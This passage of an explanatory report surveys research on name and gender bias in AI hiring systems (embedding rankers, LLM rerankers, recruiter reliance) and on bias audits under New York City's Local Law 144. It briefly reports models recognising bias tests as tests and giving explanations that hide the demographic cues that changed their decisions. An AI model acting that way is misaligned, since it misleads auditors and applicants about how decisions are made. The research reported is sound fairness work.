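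Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a model that keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. Changing the name in a short professional profile changed the profile's score by 11.4% on average. Replacing "Emily" with an invented word such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 13.7%, while changing a number word changed it by only 1.5%. Each comparison used only five pairs of names or words. In a larger test with 60 names, race and gender labels together predicted part of each name's effect, but so did its letters. Because spelling and group membership are correlated, Kong could not separate their effects.

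Name effects are still unacceptable, because a name is not a good reason for an applicant to lose a place, whichever group it suggests. But if scores differ as much between names from the same group as between names from different groups, the remedy is to delete names from resumes or make the model ignore them, rather than to adjust scores by race.

The evidence on race remains narrow. These appear to be the only two substantial published experiments that rank name-swapped resumes by plain cosine similarity, and together they cover seven models. Both use English resumes, Black and white names and a single surname, and their resume sources overlap. One classifies Jackson as a Black man's name and Sylvester as a white man's name, while the other does the reverse. Other studies have given matched profiles to chat models, including *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which used 24,024 Black–white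 pairs, but chat models don't rank by cosine similarity.

### Languages with grammatical gender

A French job title often reveals the writer's gender, even without a name. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested how embedding models respond to such wording. The researchers work for Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers. They used language models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages and, for 669 of them, a twin that differs only in gendered wording. Eleven open embedding models then ranked the profiles against 200 project descriptions.

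Each twin was ranked against the same unchanged pool as its original. The main measure, top-10 overlap, is the share of cases in which both versions reach the top ten, out of those in which at least one does. A direction score from −1 to 1 shows which version tends to rank higher, with negative values meaning the masculine one does.

| Model | Overlap, French | Overlap, Spanish | Overlap, German | Mean rank change, French | Direction, French |
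|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 525 | −0.99 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 152 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 106 | −0.22 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 114 | −0.04 |

In English and Dutch, the overlap was 1.00 for all 11 models. This is weak evidence about names, because the two versions of each English profile differ in only a few pronouns and the Dutch versions may hardly differ at all. With E5 in French, when one version of a profile reached the top ten, the other usually did not, and nearly all the changes favored the masculine version. The average change of 525 places overstates the practical effect, since most of it happened far below the places a recruiter would look at.

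Arctic Embed was the best of the 11 models at finding suitable freelancers for the project descriptions, and it showed almost no bias toward either gender in French. A company could therefore have avoided E5's bias without giving up accuracy. But even with Arctic Embed, only one version of the resume made the top ten in a quarter of the French cases and almost half of the Spanish ones, so gendered wording still affects the ranking even though neither gender gains much overall.

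Translating resumes into English before embedding them, as ManpowerGroup does, should remove most of this signal, although the translation is intended for another purpose. A ranker that works only in French would not get this benefit.

### ManpowerGroup's nine metrics

Most of the models above are off-the-shelf, and training on hiring data can change the results. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a matching model trained on resumes that employers had accepted or rejected, 72% of them from men. Adding gender to the training resumes widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10% in one version of the model and 6% in another.

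In August 2026, Yashwant and colleagues published a method for auditing a fine-tuned ranker like ManpowerGroup's. Language models write resumes without identity cues for 100 base candidates, then produce altered versions that are supposed to keep the same qualifications. The example covers five jobs and ten treatments: a neutral baseline and nine sets of cues about sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. Race is not a separate category. The closest cue is a North African name, which the researchers combine with sex, so they can't attribute an effect of "female with a North African name" to either sex or the name's origin alone.

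The paper describes its method as changing one trait at a time, but each of the nine treatments in its example changes two to four. One makes the candidate female, older and disabled. Opposite effects within a treatment could cancel out, particularly since some treatments add fluency in English or Arabic, which an employer might reasonably value.

The method's rank-based metrics are easiest to understand with ten invented candidates and a shortlist of three:

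| Candidate | Baseline rank | Rank with cue 1 | Rank with cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| G | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Mean rank change is the average number of places that candidates move, up or down. With cue 1, six of the ten candidates move one place each, so the mean is 6/10 = 0.6. With cue 2, the moves add up to 28 places, so the mean is 2.8. The flip rate is the share of all candidates who cross the shortlist cutoff in either direction. Cue 1 moves C off the shortlist and D onto it, so its flip rate is 2/10, or 20%. Retention is the share of the original shortlist that stays on it, which is two out of three (67%) with cue 1. Cue 2 moves candidates much further on average but leaves the same three on the shortlist, so its flip rate is zero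 and its retention is 100%.

In ManpowerGroup's results, 86 of the 90 combinations of metric and treatment passed, four were borderline and none failed. The average score rose by between 0.0013 and 0.0074, within the tolerance of 0.02. Retention in the top ten ranged from 84% to 92%, against a minimum of 80%, and flip rates ranged from 1.6% to 3.2%, against a maximum of 5%. One borderline result came from the treatment that made candidates female, older and disabled, which moved them by 5.33 places on average, just over the limit of five. The other three were treatments that fell slightly short on nDCG, a measure of how near the top the suitable candidates are. One of these was the neutral baseline, so that warning concerned ranking quality rather than bias.

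The number of passes overstates the evidence, because several metrics repeat each other. With *n* candidates, a shortlist of *K* places and retention *R*, everyone who leaves the shortlist makes room for someone else, so

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{2K(1-R)}{n}$$

Three of the audit's nine metrics (retention, flip rate and "impact ratio") measure the same thing. With 100 candidates and ten places, a retention of 84% always means a flip rate of 3.2%, which is what the audit reports. The impact ratio is a treatment's retention divided by the baseline's, which is always 100%, so it equals the treatment's retention.

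This impact ratio also differs from the one in employment law. The method ranks candidates only against others with the same treatment, so the older disabled women compete with one another for ten places and the young men of the baseline compete for a separate ten. Because each treatment has 100 candidates, the selection rates are equal by design, and the legal impact ratio would be 1 however biased the model was.

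For the same reason, the rank-based metrics can't detect a penalty that falls equally on everyone in a group. If a cue lowered all ten invented candidates' scores by 0.05, their order would stay the same, and the audit would show no rank changes, no flips and full retention. Only the average score would change. In a mixed pool, though, all ten might fall below people without the cue. Malt's design avoids this problem by ranking each altered profile against an unchanged pool, and Wilson and Caliskan avoided it by putting all the copies in one pool.

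The borderline rank change is hard to interpret without a control. All nine treatments moved candidates by between 4.3 and 5.3 places, including those that barely changed the average score. Rewriting a resume with a language model may cause that much movement by itself. A tenth altered version with new wording but no identity cues would have shown how much rewriting alone moves candidates. Seshadri and colleagues used same-group names as a similar control.

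Parsing may also prevent names and addresses from reaching the ranker, as in ManpowerGroup's matching system. A system may therefore pass the audit because of its parser, which would be little evidence that the embedding model is unbiased.

A staffing company that sells this kind of matching wrote the audit. The company has not released the code, resumes or prompts, though outsiders can ask for access. The researchers ran the example only once, say it doesn't describe any deployed system, and call for repeated trials before anyone relies on such results for legal purposes.

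### Resumes written by language models

ManpowerGroup and Malt used only generated resumes, and Seshadri and colleagues used them for their main results. Researchers can control what goes into such resumes and publish them without exposing personal data. However, generated resumes tend to resemble one another. Malt's synthetic profiles had a vocabulary of 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in an equally large sample of real ones. When resumes are alike, their scores bunch together, and a small change in score moves a candidate past more rivals. In the commercial models, changing the gender of a name excluded an average of 32% of generated resumes from the top groups, compared with 25% of those from the public dataset, though the generated ones also covered a narrower range of fields. Experiments on synthetic resumes may therefore exaggerate how much names matter in a real pool.

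A second problem is that a language model asked to add identity cues may also change the qualifications. Seshadri and colleagues asked a model to give each candidate awards, clubs and volunteering that reflect their background. For a product manager named Latoya Williams, it added membership in the Stanford University Black Students Association. For Heather Williams, who had the same original resume, it added the Stanford University Women in Business Society. An embedding model might reasonably place the second club closer to a business job, so it is unclear whether race explains all of the large extra exclusion of Black candidates in that test.

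Yashwant and colleagues propose checking for such changes by measuring how far the altered resume's score moves from the original's. But they also use this quantity to measure bias, so a large value could mean either that the ranker is biased or that the resume got worse. Malt had one researcher check its twins by hand. Using a few lines of code to replace a name avoids the problem, which is a good reason to keep using names even though they are only one of the signals in a resume.

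## What language models and recruiters do with the shortlist

Employers rarely choose whom to interview from an embedding ranking alone. A reranker or a recruiter can add to the first ranking's bias or offset some of it, so testing the embedding model alone doesn't show how the whole system treats applicants.

### What a reranker can and cannot change

The 20 resumes that reach the reranker in ConFit v3 would make a very long prompt, so Yu and colleagues have it rank four at a time, working up from the bottom in overlapping groups. With a step of two places, for example, it would order ranks 17 to 20, then 15 to 18, and so on up to the top. A candidate who comes first in every group can climb from 20th place to first in one pass.

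The result is always a new order of the same 20 resumes:

$$(R_1,\dots,R_{20})\;\rightarrow\;(R_{\pi(1)},\dots,R_{\pi(20)})$$

where π is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 20. Suppose that a name effect lowers a woman from 18th to 23rd among 1,000 applicants. The reranker might have put her first, but it never receives her resume. Even a reranker biased in favor of women could only help the women who made the top 20.

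The first stage therefore limits how many suitable candidates can survive both stages. Liang and Cao's improved model kept 78% of suitable candidates in its top 50. If a reranker kept 90% of those, 70% of suitable candidates would remain (0.78 × 0.90), and a perfect reranker would leave 78%. Sending more resumes to the reranker raises this limit but costs more. At the average of 1,238 tokens per resume in Yu and colleagues' main dataset, 20 resumes come to about 25,000 tokens and 100 to about 124,000.

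The embedding order can also influence the reranker's choices among the resumes it receives. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 language models choosing between two resumes picked the one listed first 63.5% of the time. If a reranker reads resumes in the order of the embedding ranking, a candidate whose name helped at the first stage may get a second advantage from being listed earlier. The effect seems weaker in newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five current models ranked four applications at a time, and being listed first improved an application's rank by only 0.11 places. Shuffling the resumes before each comparison would prevent the advantage from consistently going to the same people.

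Yu and colleagues removed names, ages and genders from their training data, but their prompt includes a checklist of "non-negotiable requirements" with entries for age restrictions and physical fitness. An employer could therefore introduce discrimination through the instructions alone. They also note that little research exists on bias in rerankers of this kind. Most of the evidence comes from studies of language models that judge resumes without an earlier embedding stage.

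### Matched resumes given to generative models

Generative models answer in text, so researchers can ask them to score a resume, accept or reject it, or choose between candidates. In most of these experiments, the models slightly favor women. The results for race are mixed, but in several experiments the models favor Black candidates. By contrast, the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested mostly favored white names in their main experiment.

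*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses the most realistic materials, the resumes and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application had eight versions, one to signal each combination of four races and two genders. Eight models rated every version from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than white ones. In the supplement to the published article, which covers 11 models, these gaps amount to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The differences are largest when the employer hires only the highest-rated applicants.

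An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points lower than white candidates on average, but this average hides larger differences by gender. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.223 points higher, Black women 0.379 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. Averaging the men's and women's figures within each race puts Black candidates 0.038 points above white men and white candidates 0.112 above, which gives the small overall gap.

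About 35% of the resumes scored at least 80 points. With that score as the cutoff, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, and Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely. The four-fifths rule would not flag these differences, because even the impact ratio of Black men to Black women would be above 0.9. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of a later version of the study with five models, reports that all five favored women and most penalized Black men.

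Other researchers asked for decisions instead of scores. Rozado gave each pair of resumes to the models twice, with the male and female names swapped the second time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also asked for a yes or no but added details about the employer to the prompt. In the table, a plus sign means the models favored Black candidates or women.

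| Study | Task | Black vs. white candidates | Women vs. men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate from 1 to 5 | + (moderate) | + (moderate) |
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | −0.07 points | +0.45 points |
| Rozado | Choose one of two | Not tested | + (women chosen 56.9% of the time) |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | −2.1 percentage points | −1.9 percentage points |
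| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, later models | Yes or no | 0 to +3.0 percentage points | −0.1 to +5.8 percentage points |
| Karvonen and Marks, with employer details | Yes or no | Up to +12 percentage points | +, usually smaller |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Yes or no (also rated and ranked) | −0.2 percentage points, not significant | Not significant |

Language models do not always favor women. *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men* reports that, across 332,044 Indian job ads, mid-sized open models recommended women for callbacks less often than equally qualified men, especially for higher-paying jobs.

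### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that developers changed how they train their models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white and male names, while no later model did so significantly. Its researchers suggest that the bias was reversed by post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training in the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). Embedding models usually get contrastive training instead, which might explain why their results differ. However, none of these studies compares the same model before and after post-training.

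The model's age can't be the whole explanation, because Gaebler's and An's teams both found that GPT-3.5 favored women. The three studies used different resumes, names and questions, and may have used different releases of GPT-3.5. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* required a one-word answer, while Gaebler and colleagues had the model summarize the candidate before giving a rating. The evidence for a trend is weak when it starts from one 2023 model and one prompt, and other prompts reverse that model's gender preference.

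The format of the question also affects the results. When Rozado's models rated resumes one at a time instead of choosing between two, women's advantage shrank to 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant gap. A forced choice between two nearly equal resumes can turn a tiny preference into a decision. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and varied the quality of the resumes, and found no significant preference in any format. Their result doesn't show that the newer models they used would have passed Rozado's test.

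Context can have a larger effect than format. Karvonen and Marks included instructions against discrimination in every prompt, and with a simple prompt the four open models they tested showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

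This makes Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring 2026 result harder to interpret. Their estimate for yes-or-no hiring decisions is precise, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points. But they used short prompts that don't name an employer, the setting where Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran also had only 12 base resumes for hiring, which may include very few borderline candidates.

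Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models ranked all four copies equally every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications. An employer that tests a reranker this way would get a perfect result but learn almost nothing about how it ranks different people.

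Disguising the test by using different resumes can also make differences in resume quality look like racial bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, Black names scored 0.32 points lower than white names because a flaw in the schedule had put Black names on weaker resumes. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same resumes.

A company that can edit a model's internal vectors has a stronger remedy than instructions. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in which these vectors differ between texts that signal different races, and did the same for gender. They then set every vector's component along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

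$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}-b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. If one group's average component is 0.9 and the other's is 0.3, every vector ends up with 0.6. This cut the gaps in open models to below 2.5 percentage points. It also worked when the only cue was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, which deleting names would leave in. The cost ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. An employer that only has access to a model through a vendor can't do this.

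### What recruiters do with a ranking

People can adopt a system's bias when they review its output, though vendors often cite human review as a safeguard. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen resumes with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without recommendations, or with racially neutral ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. An embedding ranker gives an order rather than an explicit recommendation, and recruiters may follow an order less closely.

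How closely recruiters follow the ranking probably also depends on how many applications they have. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games rather than resumes. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, and employers typically rejected applicants whom the software didn't recommend. Recruiters with fewer applications have more room to disagree with the ranking. The paper cites earlier research in which applicants ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

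A fair ranking doesn't guarantee a fair shortlist, because the recruiter may prefer one group or stop reading early. Suppose the top 50 candidates are 25 men and 25 women, but the first 20 are 13 men and seven women. A recruiter who stops after 20 sees almost twice as many men as women, even without favoring either group.

A recruiter may not be able to detect a reranker's bias from its written reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of models whose decisions showed significant gaps and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also found no mention in the explanations for 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. The stated reasons were ordinary professional ones, so a recruiter who read only one version of a resume would have had no sign that the name had mattered.

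### When opposite biases cancel

Opposite biases in an embedding model and a reranker can cancel, like those of the ranking and the recruiters in the earlier example of callbacks. In this invented case, the embedding model favors white names, the reranker favors Black ones, and 1,000 equally qualified applicants of each race apply:

| Stage | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
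| Embedding model passes | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Reranker keeps | 60 of 120 (50%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0.67 for white applicants |
| Whole system | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 1.00 |

An unbiased embedding model would have passed 100 applicants from each group, so 20 Black applicants were wrongly cut at the first stage. The reranker's preference helped only Black applicants who had already made the list. An unbiased reranker would have kept 60% of each group, or 72 of the 120 white applicants, so 12 white applicants lost places at the second stage. An audit of only the final numbers would miss both biases.

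Effects can also cancel within one model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two versions of a profile in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favored the white name in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443. The reported gap of 2.1 percentage points is the difference, (953 − 443) / 24,024, but changing only the name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 3.0 points, and the name changed 15.2% of decisions. These changes may not all be due to race.

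A system that favors one group in a name-swapping test may not advance that group more often. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 rated the same application slightly higher under a Black or Hispanic name. Among the real applicants, however, a larger share of white candidates received a rating of 4 or more. Removing names and pronouns changed the impact ratios very little, so the gap came mostly from other differences between the applications.

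An auditor can run matched resumes through the complete system and count changes in both directions after every stage to reveal biases that cancel each other out. The auditor would also need impact ratios for real applicants and would have to test with the employer's own prompt. A vendor that tests its reranker with a generic prompt may find no bias, but a client may then introduce bias by adding a paragraph about company culture.

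## Bias audits published under New York City's law

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City to publish impact ratios for real applicants, which a name-swapping experiment can't provide. These ratios reflect everything that affects a ranking, including names, proxies and document length. Because they also reflect real differences in qualifications, they can't prove bias or rule it out on their own. The published audits also have two more basic problems: employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the figure they must report for a scoring tool can look reassuring even when the shortlist is very unequal.

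### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the details in a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023. The city's own pages don't appear to show a change to the rule, though some websites report that it changed in 2026. In the summer of 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the 2023 version as the adopted rule, and the agency's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no other.

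The rule covers scores, recommendations and rankings. One of its examples, a list of candidates arranged by how well their cover letters match the job description, comes close to describing an embedding ranker. But the rule covers a ranking only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. An employer whose recruiters read resumes from the top of the list and then choose for themselves could argue that the ranking is just one factor and so isn't covered, even if nobody reads the bottom half of the list.

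The rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. A staffing agency that searches its stored resumes for each new job order, as ManpowerGroup does, may be ranking people who never applied for that job, and the law probably doesn't cover them.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit must compare two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and all 14 combinations. Including the combinations is a strength because several of the experiments described earlier found different effects for Black men and Black women, which an average by race would hide.

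The law does not require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy. A ranker could move every applicant over 50 to the bottom and still have perfect impact ratios in its audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the law's short list of groups and narrow definition of covered tools partly to industry lobbying.

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants at one or more employers. An employer may rely on an audit of other companies' data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can be any other data. The rule doesn't define "statistically significant".

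The employer then posts the results on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their rates and their impact ratios. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data but must still report its size and rate. The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool but doesn't have to offer them an alternative. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

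The law sets no pass mark. In one of the rule's examples of a proper audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though doing so might violate other discrimination laws.

### Why the median can mislead

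If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the audit reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, as an embedding ranker does, the audit reports the scoring rate:

$$\text{scoring rate of a group}=\frac{\text{members of the group who score above the median}}{\text{all members of the group}}$$

The impact ratio here compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. An auditor can calculate this without knowing where each employer sets its cutoff, but few employers with many applicants interview half of them, so the median is usually not the cutoff they use.

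Here is an invented example with 500 applicants in each of two groups:

| Cutoff | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 260 of 500 (52%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Top 100 | 65 of 500 (13%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | 0.54 |

The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. But if it interviews only the top 100, members of group A are almost twice as likely to get an interview.

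A difference this large requires more than a lower average for group B. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a ratio of 0.92 at the median would correspond to 0.84 in the top 100. A ratio of 0.54 would also require group A's scores to be about 21% more spread out. This might happen if some members of group A copied phrases from the job description into their resumes, which would move them to the top of the ranking without much effect on the middle. The published ratio can also overstate a gap. If 300 members of group A and 200 of group B scored above the median but the top 100 were evenly split, the employer would publish a ratio of 0.67 even though the shortlist had no gap.

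The bell curves also show how large a name effect would have to be for an audit to flag it. Suppose men's and women's resumes are equally good, and the ranker lowers every woman's score by the same amount because of her name. The ratio at the median drops below 0.8 only when the penalty exceeds 0.28 standard deviations. At that penalty, the women's ratio in the top 10% is 0.61. An audit with a top-10% cutoff would flag a penalty of 0.13 standard deviations, less than half as large.

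Even that calculation assumes that the men's and women's resumes are equally good. If the women's would have scored 0.28 standard deviations higher without names, the same penalty would bring the ratio to exactly 1.00, and the audit would show no disparity. Every woman would still have lost places because of her name, but only a matched-resume test would reveal the penalty.

Cosine similarities cause a further problem when an auditor combines scores from different jobs, because their general level depends on the wording of the job description. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a warehouse job and score between 0.70 and 0.80, while 20 men and 80 women apply for a nursing job and score between 0.50 and 0.60. Every warehouse applicant is above the median of all 200 scores and every nursing applicant is below it, so 80% of the men and 20% of the women score above the median, and the ratio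 is 0.25. It would be 0.25 even if the ranker put every woman ahead of every man for both jobs. An auditor can avoid this by converting scores to ranks within each job before combining them, but the rule doesn't require it.

Gerchick and colleagues also criticize the median cutoff as unrealistic and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. Adding cutoffs at the top 5%, 10% and 25% would be a simple start and would require no new data, since the auditor already needs everyone's score to find the median.

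### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities tried to collect every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching career pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool for one position or set of jobs.

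The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because much of that software may not rank applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

The audits cover very different kinds of tools. Gerchick and colleagues cite audits of Eightfold's matching model, RippleMatch's Fit Score and ADP's Candidate Relevancy, which appear to match applicants with jobs. They also cite audits of HireVue's scores for traits such as agreeableness and of a HackerRank system that detects plagiarism. The overall figures therefore describe automated hiring tools in general and can't show how embedding rankers perform.

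In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. Gerchick and colleagues also counted the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate results, and 23% of these included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the results with a low ratio, a group of nonwhite applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

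Chance alone is likely to produce some ratios this low, because each group's rate is divided by the highest of up to 14 rates. Suppose each of the 14 combinations of sex and race has 50 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of scoring above the median. The highest group rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of 0.61. With 500 applicants in each group, the lowest ratio would typically be 0.86. A low ratio therefore means little without the number of applicants, and neither the law nor the rule requires a significance test.

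Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had interpreted the rule differently and left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. This choice can determine whether a group falls below the threshold. In the rule's culture-fit example, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.78 compared with Hispanic applicants, the highest-scoring group, but would have a ratio of 1.33 compared with white applicants.

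Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the job in 62%. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart in 2024, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

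### Other companies' data and invented data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but a reader often can't tell whose, because an auditor may combine records from many employers without stating how much came from each. An employer that has never used the tool can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Its results might be quite different, since employers hire for different jobs and set different cutoffs.

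Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical HireVue results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The law may well allow this. But an applicant to one of these companies would learn little from its audit about how that company uses the tool, and a researcher who counted the audits separately would count the same evidence several times.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, and in 9% the type of data was unclear. Some of the test data had no connection to how the tool treats applicants. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores give every group the same chance of exceeding the median, so the ratios are close to 1 in a large enough sample, however biased the tool is. Another audit's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

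Test data could be far more useful if an auditor submitted matched resumes with different names, as Wilson and Caliskan did, and measured the effect of names directly. But the rule treats test data only as a substitute for missing records. In the rule's own example, an employer with three years of data may not rely on an audit that uses test data. That restriction makes sense if the test data would be random numbers, but it also means that a matched-resume experiment can't replace the historical audit of an established tool. Auditors may still add such an experiment, because the rule sets only minimum requirements.

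### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Employers usually learn applicants' race and sex from voluntary questions, and many applicants don't answer. The audit leaves these people out of its calculations and reports only how many there were. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. Suppose that a group has $a_{\text{app}}$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $a_{\text{sel}}$, and that *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two extremes:

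$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}}+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{a_{\text{sel}}+x}{a_{\text{app}}+x}$$

The left side is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the right side is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing both sides by the highest group's reported rate gives bounds on the impact ratio.

A resume-screening example in the City of New York's rule shows how wide the bounds can be. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the Black applicants' impact ratio is 0.84. According to a note, another 250 people were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 420/640, or 65.6%. Black applicants would then have the highest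 selection rate, and white applicants' impact ratio would be 0.79.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people who skipped the question are very unlikely to all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same racial makeup as the known ones, which would make about 38 of the 250 Black. The ratio then ranges from 0.77 if the tool rejected all 38 to 0.94 if it selected them all. Even under this assumption, a tool that appears to pass could fail if the missing answers were known.

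Across the published audits that disclosed how many answers were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These figures show how little the audits establish, but they don't estimate how many tools would fail. The calculation also includes ratios that were already below 0.8, so not all of the 70% are passes that could become failures.

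The auditor can usually narrow the bounds, because the employer knows which of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 110 of the 250, about the same proportion as among everyone else. Even if all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate would be 280/640, or 43.8%, and the ratio would be 0.85, almost the same as reported. The ratio could still fall below 0.8 if the unknown Black applicants were mostly among the 140 whom the tool rejected, but the auditor could rule out that the tool rejected everyone who skipped the question. The law doesn't require employers to publish the number of unknown applicants selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

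### Null compliance

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

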